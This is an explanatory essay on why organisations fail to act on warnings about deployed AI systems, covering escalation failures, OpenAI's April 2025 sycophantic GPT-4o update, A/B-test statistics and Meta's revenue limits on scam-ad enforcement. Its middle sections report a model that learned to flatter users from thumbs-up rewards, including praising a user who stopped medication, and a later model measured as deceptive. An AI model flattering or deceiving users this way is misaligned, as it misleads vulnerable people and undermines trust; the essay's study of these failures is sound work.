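# Why companies fail to act on known risks in the AI systems they run: commercial pressure, internal warnings and whistleblowing

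## From finding to decision: the steps a warning has to pass

A company's employees are often the first to learn that one of its AI systems is hurting people, or could, because they read the complaints, run the tests and have the logs. Whether the company then changes the system, switches it off or carries on depends a good deal on what happens to the warning on its way from the employee who found the problem to a manager who can act on it.

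A *deployed system* is an AI system already in use by, or acting on, people outside the team that built it, and each later update to it also counts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the US standards agency NIST, uses nearly the same threshold, the point at which a system enters "at least partial working operation". A *known risk* is a possible harm that at least one person in the organisation has identified, whether or not anyone has measured it or written it down. This is a low bar, since that person may be a junior contractor and may be mistaken.

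### The six steps

A warning about a known risk changes a deployed system only if six things happen in turn:

1. Someone notices the problem.
2. That person judges it serious.
3. That person speaks.
4. Colleagues relay the concern upwards.
5. The concern reaches someone with *authority to halt*: the recognised power to stop, restrict or roll back the system without first winning the agreement of those who profit from it.
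6. The person with that authority acts.

*Escalation*, the usual word for the middle of this sequence, means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act on it.

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website, using a language model rented from an AI developer. After an update, the bot starts telling some customers who take warfarin, a blood thinner, that they can safely add ibuprofen, although the combination can cause serious bleeding. The bot has 200,000 conversations about medicines a day and gives the bad answer in one of every 10,000, so about 20 people a day get it.

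A customer-service agent looking into a refund complaint happens to read one of the transcripts and notices a wrong answer. She types the same question into the bot three times and gets the correct answer each time. She now has to judge whether the error is a danger or a one-off glitch, and the categories of her job push her towards the glitch. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, calls this an interpretive deficit, and gives the example of a developer who knows that a cache keeps data for 72 hours after deletion but sees only a technical trade-off, not a privacy problem. Suppose the agent has a brother on warfarin, so she decides that the error is serious and tells her team leader.

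The team leader passes the warning on as a ticket that reads "occasional inaccurate product information, one report". Gogoll lists several ways a concern weakens at this stage: a colleague recasts it as a technical task, sends it to the legal department without the details that made it alarming, or tells the person who raised it that it is outside her field. The ticket reaches the company's medical adviser, who understands it at once but has no power to switch anything off. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, describes ethics teams at large AI companies in the same position, visible but without authority over releases. The paper is a desk study of public documents, so it is weak evidence of what happens inside those companies.

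In the pharmacy chain, the chief operating officer has the authority to halt the system but hears about the answer nine days after the agent read it. By then, about 180 people have received that answer. The officer can restore the previous version, block questions about medicines, order a week of measurement or change nothing. If the officer orders the measurement without a block, roughly another 140 people will get the answer during that week.

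This sequence resembles an older one from social psychology. Bibb Latané and John Darley studied why bystanders fail to help in emergencies, and *Empowering bystanders*, an article on academic bullying, lists their five steps: notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, take personal responsibility, choose a way to help, and carry it out. A bystander can usually act directly, but the customer-service agent needs someone to pass on her warning and someone to receive it, which adds places where it can fail.

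Losses multiply across the six steps, so if each step let four warnings in five through, only about one in four would survive them all (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Gogoll gives a similar example, with illustrative rather than measured numbers, of a single software decision that raises ten ethically relevant issues. Somebody in the organisation can see six of them, three of those are recognised, and one is taken seriously enough to shape the decision. The other nine have no effect. In a real company the steps also affect one another, because employees who have seen earlier warnings change nothing have less reason to give the next one.

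### What is particular to AI in use

An engineer can find a faulty brake by taking the car apart. But a language model may give different answers to the same question, as Rao and colleagues point out, so the agent could learn almost nothing from her three correct answers. Testing before release has the same weakness. If one conversation in 10,000 produces a bad answer, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of showing none, and the pharmacy chain would need to test about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small trial and still fail across billions of requests. Their method partly addresses this by forecasting rare behaviour at up to a thousand times as many queries as the developer tested.

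Harm spread thinly over many users also produces few complaints. A customer who gets wrong advice in a confident tone has no reason to report it. New York City ran a chatbot that gave businesses wrong information about the laws they had to follow. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society noted that workers and tenants would have to catch the error, and that they would need to know which law someone had broken before they could complain.

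A company may also update a deployed system every few weeks, and each update can invalidate earlier test results. Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people looking for help, is a real parallel to the invented pharmacy bot. Before the charity put Tessa on its website in February 2022, researchers had spent six months trying out a closed version on patients, according to Futurism's *We were not consulted about that, and we did not authorize that*. The version in the trial could only choose among prewritten responses. Later that year its vendor, Cass, added generative AI in what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a systems upgrade. The charity took Tessa offline in May 2023 after it gave a user potentially harmful answers, according to Morris (2023), *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use*.

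Rauws and the charity dispute who should have caught it. Rauws said that the contract covered the change. The charity's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would not have agreed to it, according to WYSU (2023), a public radio station carrying an NPR report. Rauws also said, in Futurism's retelling, that "in most cases it performed really well", which may well be true, but the harm lies in the remaining cases.

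The same gap can open wherever one company develops a model and another uses it. European law calls the developer of a system its *provider* and the company using it the *deployer*. In the pharmacy case, the pharmacy chain knows its customers but has not seen what changed in the model. The developer knows about the change but does not know that people on warfarin are asking the model about painkillers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply chain that no single organisation controls from end to end. With general-purpose models, the developer's work is also further from the eventual harm, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025).

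Some rules divide the work between developers and downstream companies. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives each task to whoever has the information and ability to do it, so the developer runs the tests that require access to the model and the downstream company reports problems back. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must cooperate. Even so, Rao and colleagues list who monitors a deployed system among the questions the field has not settled. Teams within a company also leave problems to each other. Product managers interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) often assumed that a dedicated ethics or compliance unit was dealing with ethical problems.

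Stopping, by contrast, is often technically easy. A company that kept the previous version of its model can usually restore it quickly, as OpenAI did within days of a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025. But withdrawing the new version can hurt the business. The new version may have cut call-centre costs or raised sales, other products may already depend on it, and withdrawing it would show customers that something went wrong. The old version may also have faults, so rolling back is not automatically the safe choice.

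### Three different failures

After a harm comes to light, people tend to say that the company "knew" or "should have known", which can describe three different situations.

In one, nobody knew of the risk, either because no one noticed the transcripts that showed it or because the people who did took them for a glitch. A harder version arises when the organisation has all the relevant facts but no single person knows enough of them to see the risk. Gogoll imagines an insurer whose data engineer knows that a pricing model uses neighbourhood data, whose lawyers know the rules on racial discrimination, and whose actuaries know where the prices apply. Together, these facts show that the system may charge people more because of their race. Until somebody puts them together, the risk is not known in the sense used here, though it will look obvious to an outsider who reads the files later.

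In some cases, someone knew about the risk and did not report it. In others, someone reported it and was overruled. A warning that seems to have been overruled may instead have been lost on its way up, without any senior person rejecting it. The employee who raised it sees no difference, but leaders should be judged very differently if the chief operating officer read the warning and carried on than if he or she only ever saw "one report".

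Executives can't tell whether their staff missed a risk or knew about it and said nothing. According to West's summary in *Best In Brief*, Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman divide the prevention of foreseeable disasters into recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. An executive whose staff kept quiet will sincerely report a failure of recognition. Better testing won't fix that, because the staff already knew about the risk. Similarly, a hotline won't help much where staff already speak freely but are overruled.

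Some evidence suggests that engineers can recognise a risk and still be unable to act on it. In the survey behind *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 123 software practitioners said that their software raised ethical issues. Of those who answered the follow-up questions, 25% said they could rarely or never intervene, and 19% said they rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports interviews in which engineers readily named risks in their systems and safeguards they wanted, but lacked the authority or support to act. These are engineers' own accounts of ethical concerns of every kind, so they don't show how often a specific danger in a deployed system went unreported, or how often the engineer was right.

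### Which cases become public, and how they look afterwards

Suppose the pharmacy chain receives 100 warnings about its chatbot in a year, and ten of them are correct. Its managers judge warnings well, acting on eight of the ten and rightly setting aside most of the other 90. But they ignore two correct warnings, and people get hurt. A journalist or a court is likely to find only those two. A company that received just two warnings, both correct, and ignored them would look the same from outside.

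Most known AI cases became public through harms, leaks or lawsuits. For instance, press reports that OpenAI employees had wanted to alert the police about a user appeared only after that user committed a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. A lawsuit can reveal internal documents, but the complaint that quotes them is one side's allegation until the company admits it or a court makes a finding.

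Public databases of AI incidents don't solve this problem. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that a harm is counted only if somebody detects it, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and finds it within scope. Counts can therefore jump for reasons other than a change in the amount of harm. When the researchers looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The twelve included individual tragedies, but also safety tests and broad summaries, one of which drew on OpenAI's own statement about its users. The increase shouldn't be read as a five-thousandfold rise in danger.

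Companies volunteer little information about AI risks and incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not disclose it in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. US rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a company may have been well aware of a risk it did not disclose. Internal incident reports would show more, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot analyse them.

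Some bad decisions, like some good ones, never become public. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependency, rarely produce an event that anyone can report. A company could ignore a correct warning about such a harm for years without a single public case.

People judge even a well-documented warning differently once the harm has happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested 76 Stanford undergraduates on a similar situation, which included a written internal warning. A city had built a drawbridge, and its own disaster commission had warned in a memorandum that debris could cause a flood and recommended considering a winter operator. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1 million, so hiring one made sense if the yearly chance of a flood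 was above 10%. Among students who had to decide beforehand, 24% would have hired the operator. Others were told that the city had not hired one and that the flood had come. They had to judge the decision on what the city knew at the time, and 57% held the city responsible. A judge's instruction to beware of hindsight made no detectable difference.

The sample was small and the students worked alone, without deliberating as a jury would. But Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a similar result with judges. The severity of the harm also affects judgments, though less. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people accounts of hospital errors and varied only what happened to the patient. Ratings of staff responsibility on a five-point scale rose from 2.99 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the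 patient died. The effect was weaker among experts in patient safety.

In the pharmacy chain example, suppose that one in every thousand people who get the bad advice suffers a serious bleed, or about one person every 50 days. On the day the ticket arrives, nobody at the company knows this figure or the one-in-10,000 rate behind it, and the chief operating officer has a single transcript that no one can reproduce. After the first bleed, the same transcript will look like proof. An ignored warning is therefore not enough to show that a decision was bad. A critic also needs to establish what the person with authority to halt the system had heard, how likely and how serious the harm looked at that point, and whether there was an easy precaution, such as blocking questions about medicines for a week while someone checked.

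## How usage metrics outweigh expert doubts

The people who decide on a launch can hear a warning and still go ahead. They usually see the benefit of an update as a number, such as the share of users who came back the next day, but they may hear about the possible harm only as a few experienced testers' impression that something is wrong with the new version. It's easier to defend a launch that the numbers support than to cancel it because of an impression.

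Usage metrics often come from an *A/B test*, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares how they behave. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had done well in such a test, even though some of its own testers had doubts. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or unwell. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

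### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two accounts describe the episode in detail. OpenAI published its own post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Some of them spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

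OpenAI began as a research organisation, and when it hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, some employees asked why usage mattered, according to Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5%.

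GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. To update it, OpenAI trained it on example answers and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

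These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, pointed instead to the unintended effects of a system message, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives.

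Before the launch, OpenAI reviewed the update in four main ways:

- Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as maths, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, and also covered questions on topics such as suicide and health. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy.
- In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers spent a long time talking to the model. Some reported that it "felt" slightly off.
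- Small A/B tests compared users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the chatbot. Users seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI calls only the safety evaluations "blocking". Even its tests for hallucination and deception served more to track progress than to stop a launch.

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. Training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test counted thumbs-up ratings among its measures of success, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well at both.

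According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had built many candidate versions, and the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety went into the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH also had to pass a "vibe check" by the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

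OpenAI then chose the favourable results over the testers' doubts. It says it launched HH because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and it now calls this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day.

Users complained almost at once. When one asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. In a more worrying exchange quoted by Georgetown Law, a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

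OpenAI returned hundreds of millions of people to the previous version, GG, which dated from late March. In its post-mortem, OpenAI described GG as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding.

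The reporters found nearly 50 mental health crises during ChatGPT conversations, in which nine people went to hospital and three died. HH is unlikely to explain most of them because it was the default for only a few days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, officially because few people still used it. Officials also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*. The model had been credited with big jumps in daily users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

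OpenAI and its employees disagree about how clear the warning about HH was. The company says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The employees describe a Slack channel about sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the Slack discussion never made it into the formal test results. In that case, the people who approved the launch may have heard only that HH felt a bit odd. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. Georgetown Law lists what the internal messages show, and who authorised the release, among its open questions.

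On either account, sycophancy in general was a known risk. OpenAI had discussed it for a while and, in its published guidelines for model behaviour (the Model Spec), had told its models to avoid it. Its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

### Why an A/B test favours the benefit

Even a company that tries to count harm will find it much harder to detect than a rise in usage. Suppose a company gives the old version of a chatbot to 100,000 users and the new one to another 100,000. With the old version, 50% of users come back each day, and with the new one 51% do. To judge whether the extra point could be luck, analysts compare it with its standard error, roughly the amount by which the difference would vary by chance if the company repeated the test:

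√(0.50 × 0.50 / 100,000 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points

The rise is about 4.5 times as large as this, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

Suppose the new version also raises the share of users who suffer a serious harm, such as a mental health crisis, from 0.05% to 0.07%. With 100,000 users in each group, that is 50 people in one and 70 in the other. For events this rare, the standard error of the difference is close to the square root of the total number of cases, √(50 + 70) ≈ 11. The 20 extra cases are about 1.8 standard errors from zero, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. An analyst would therefore report no statistically significant increase, even though there were 40% more cases.

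If the new version really causes 40% more harm, a test of this size will miss it slightly more than half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the company would need about 235,000 users in each group, compared with about 39,000 to detect the rise in daily return.

A test that finds "no significant increase" can also have missed a real one. The 95% confidence interval in this example runs from one or two fewer cases per 100,000 users to about 41 more, so harm may have nearly doubled. OpenAI estimated in spring 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to Georgetown Law. An increase of just 0.02 percentage points among that many users would affect 100,000 more people. A company could instead require a test to rule out an increase above some limit before it launches an update, so that uncertainty would count against the launch.

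This assumes that someone is counting the 50 and the 70. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. After the company released GPT-5 that August, its staff analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. This happens to match the figure in the example, but it counts everyone who showed possible signs of illness, whether or not the chatbot contributed.

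OpenAI has since described the same statistical problem in its own tests. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a safety document for two later models, explains that bad answers in sensitive situations are so rare, and the A/B tests so small, that the measurements have "wide error bars". More common faults are easier to count. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that automated monitors running on A/B test traffic found that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time.

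Some harm may even look like a benefit in usage metrics, because a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot comes back every day and raises the return rate. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a month-long study of 981 people and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may cause heavy use as well as result from it, so this doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them. But it does mean a higher return rate is not by itself evidence that users are better off. A short A/B test also can't show how a relationship with a chatbot develops over months. In its first statement about the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

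### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to doing so based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give spot checks more weight and add sycophancy tests to its launch process. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes.

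OpenAI has turned some of these concerns into tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests, introduced with an October 2025 update, for unhealthy emotional reliance and for answers to users with signs of mental illness. Both are now part of the company's review before launch. The table shows the share of answers that complied with company policy for successive versions of the faster "Instant" model. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so failures are much rarer in ordinary use.

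| Version | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | 99.5% | 93.8% |

The October update was a great improvement. GPT-5.1 Instant then did worse than that update on both tests, with about twice as many failures on mental health and four times as many on emotional reliance. OpenAI launched it anyway, calling the declines slight and pointing out that it still did better than the August version. In early A/B tests, its answers seemed slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI said it would keep investigating.

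When GPT-5.2 came out a month later, OpenAI wrote that the new models had especially improved on these tests. That is true of mental health, and of emotional reliance in the slower "Thinking" model, but a table from OpenAI shows that the Instant model's score for emotional reliance fell slightly again.

The release of GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 was similar. The model's score on self-harm fell from 92.3% to 89.5%. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) that it saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm during online experiments, and that it will investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. If those experiments were as small as the ones for GPT-5.1, they could easily have missed an increase.

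None of these launches breaks OpenAI's May 2025 promise to consider behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and a company that blocked every update with a lower score on any test would hardly release anything. But if a measured decline doesn't stop a launch, it's hard to be confident that a tester's unease would. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but that model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, so the decision did not rest on impressions alone.

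The closest public example of doubts stopping a launch is "adult mode", a feature for erotic conversations that Altman announced in October 2025. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed it in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. They warned that it could foster unhealthy emotional dependency and that minors would get around the protections. OpenAI had already told them it planned to go ahead.

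In March, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes reasons beyond the advisers' doubts. Engineers had trouble stopping the models from producing illegal scenarios, and some investors saw a "relatively small upside". The age check also misclassified about one user in ten. The Decoder reports that the system at times took roughly 12% of minors for adults, which could have let in millions of teenagers. OpenAI therefore had a measured failure rate to support the advisers' doubts, and it expected little benefit from the feature. In April 2025, it had neither of these reasons to hold back.

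OpenAI may also have quietly dropped other updates because testers disliked them, so the lack of a clear example is only weak evidence that the company has not kept its promise.

Model Behavior, the team that objected to HH, is no longer a separate team. In August 2025, OpenAI told staff that the team's roughly 14 researchers would join Post Training, the larger group that improves models after their initial training, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. This could give them more influence while a model is still being developed, but it also means they report to the head of the group whose work they assess.

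### The case for trusting the metrics

OpenAI's managers had a reasonable argument for launching HH, because testers often worry about changes that turn out to be harmless. Suppose each of 14 testers independently doubts one in five harmless updates. At least one tester will then object to about 96% of harmless updates (1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.96). If any doubt could stop a launch, almost no updates would be released, even those that make the product safer. Users would have had to wait for the October 2025 improvement in answers on mental health, for example, until every tester was satisfied.

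Experts can also mistake the cause of a problem. In 2024, outside testers with early access to OpenAI's humanlike voice mode thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" at the end. This suggested that the voice was creating an attachment, and it helped prompt OpenAI's research with MIT. But the researchers found that voice made no difference to people's outcomes. Some HH testers correctly sensed a problem but complained about tone and style. A manager who took them literally might have made the model less chatty and left the flattery in place.

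Specialists with more time don't always agree either. Before one release, OpenAI had 170 physicians and psychologists review more than 1,800 answers to users in mental health situations, and Platformer notes that there is not always consensus.

A good A/B result shouldn't cancel out a doubt about something the test doesn't measure. Suppose one update in 20 is harmful, and the testing team raises a concern about 60% of harmful updates and 20% of harmless ones. When the team raises a concern, the chance that the update is harmful rises from 5% to about 14%. If a flattering model wins A/B tests at least as often as a good one, winning the test doesn't lower that chance. About six out of seven concerns would be false alarms, so cancelling the launch each time would be a mistake, but a 14% chance of harming users is high enough to justify a few days of checking.

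That check can take little work. OpenAI could have shown its testers 100 pairs of answers, one from HH and one from GG, the version then in use, without telling them which was which, and asked which answer flattered the user more. If the two versions were equally flattering, the testers would pick HH about 50 times, with a standard error of 5. If they picked it 70 times, the result would be four standard errors above chance, nearly as strong as the evidence for the rise in daily return in the earlier example. Managers would still have to judge how much flattery is harmful. Because GG was itself too flattering, the testers would also have needed to compare HH with an older version.

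## How commercial targets and revenue limits restrict safety work

In the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI gave usage figures more weight than testers' doubts about a single update. Companies also turn such figures into standing targets for their staff. Some set a *revenue guardrail*, an internal limit on how much revenue a safety measure may cost. Both affect safety work before anyone raises a warning, because they influence how employees spend their time and which fixes they think are worth proposing.

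### The multitask model

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the underlying problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers are also supposed to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which tests measure badly, and a bonus for scores gives them a reason to spend less time on these.

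In a simple version of the model, an employee puts effort *x* into a task that her employer can measure and effort *y* into one that it can't. She gets a salary plus a bonus *b* for each unit of *x*. Working costs her C(*x* + *y*) in tiredness and lost free time, which depends only on how much she does in total. She therefore chooses *x* and *y* to maximise:

salary + *b* × *x* − C(*x* + *y*)

If she moves an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one, she gets no more tired and earns *b* more. Any bonus, however small, therefore leads her to put all her effort into the measured task. Without a bonus, she doesn't mind how she divides her time. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a salary alone, so she does that amount and splits it as her employer asks. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay no bonus.

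Most people also care about doing their job well, so the effect is usually less extreme. Suppose an ad reviewer divides 40 hours a week between approving new advertisers, which her employer counts, and investigating suspicious ones, which it doesn't. Suppose also that her results on each task grow with the square root of the hours she spends on it, so each extra hour achieves less than the one before. If she values both tasks' results equally, she spends 20 hours on each. If a bonus makes approvals worth twice as much to her, she spends 32 hours on approvals and 8 on investigations, because the ratio of hours is the square of the ratio of values. Nobody has told her to investigate less, and she may still believe that investigations matter.

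Holmström and Milgrom suggest that an employer can weaken the bonus or give the two tasks to different people. Technology companies often divide the tasks by setting up a separate safety team. But this protects the team only if its managers don't also hold it responsible for revenue, as a revenue guardrail does.

### Meta's limits on action against scam ads

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses automated systems to choose the ads each user sees and to estimate how likely an advertiser is to be a fraudster. In late 2025, Reuters published several articles based on internal Meta documents from the previous four years. Staff in departments such as finance, lobbying, engineering and safety wrote the documents. The articles appear in full in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

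Late in 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of its revenue that year, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Not all of this is fraud, since the category includes illegal gambling and dubious health products. Meta also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. Users who clicked on one were likely to see more, because the system picks ads to match people's interests.

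Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found a lower figure, but declined to give it. According to *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta told the newsletter Platformer that fraud made up less than 10% of revenue, but again gave no exact figure. The true share may be well below 10%, but Meta knew scam ads were a risk. In 2025 it gave them the top score in an internal ranking of its regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks.

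In the first half of 2025, the staff who vetted suspicious advertisers weren't allowed to take actions that could cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion, according to a February document that Reuters saw. "Let's be cautious," the manager in charge wrote, explaining that the limit covered revenue from both scam ads and harmless ads that the team blocked by mistake. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

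Higher-risk scam ads earned Meta about $3.5 billion every six months. If Meta lost the full price of every ad it blocked, $135 million would cover blocking less than 4% of them. In practice that sum might cover more, because Meta sells ad space by auction. When it blocks an ad, the next bidder takes the space, and Meta loses only the difference in price.

Meta's other plans are hard to reconcile with a strict limit. In October 2024, executives presented a "moderate" approach to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They then aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That cut of 2.8 percentage points is almost 19 times the guardrail. Meta may have expected other teams to make most of the cut, or legitimate advertisers to replace most of the lost revenue. If it expected neither, the limit must have been as flexible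 as Stone says.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. In 2024, it introduced "penalty bids", which made likely scammers below this threshold pay more than honest advertisers to win the same auction. Fewer scam ads would win, but Meta would earn more from each one that did, recovering some of the lost revenue. A team with a revenue guardrail therefore has a reason to prefer penalty bids to a ban. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, Meta gave up some money to reduce scams, though it also kept selling ads to companies it believed were probably fraudulent.

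Meta's rules were even looser for big customers. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open.

### The China team

In Meta's advertising business in China, staff had a measure that worked. China bans its citizens from using Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can advertise on them to people abroad, and spent over $18 billion doing so in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. In April 2024, staff told the leaders of Meta's safety operations that the company needed "significant investment to reduce growing harm".

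Meta set up a special enforcement team, and in the second half of 2024 the share of its Chinese ad revenue that came from banned ads fell from 19% to 9%. According to a document from late that year, the team was "asked to pause" its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025, the share had risen to about 16%. At 2024 levels of Chinese revenue, the increase from 9% to 16% would be worth about $1.3 billion a year.

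Reuters couldn't establish what Zuckerberg had said. Stone said that the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. Stone also said that the teams doubled their goal for reducing scams (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). He added that Meta reimposed the freeze on new agencies late in 2024 because so many of them broke the rules. Moving staff from one country to a worldwide effort can be reasonable, but in February 2025 Meta's managers wrote that they would no longer try to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of ads from elsewhere, and would only "maintain the % of global harm" from China.

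A few months later, staff found 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million worth of rule-breaking Chinese ads in a single month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts that had special protection because they belonged to Meta's partner agencies. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners, another replied that it wouldn't, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for about $2.8 million of the rule-breaking ads a month, a tenth of the total. It first checked that colleagues working on ad growth wouldn't object. Stone said that these numbers weren't final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

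In this case, the staff had noticed the problem, measured it and told colleagues. But they did not have the authority to stop it without the agreement of the people whose job was to increase revenue. They also reduced their proposal to what those people might accept, so a senior manager who saw only the proposal would have thought the problem was much smaller than it was.

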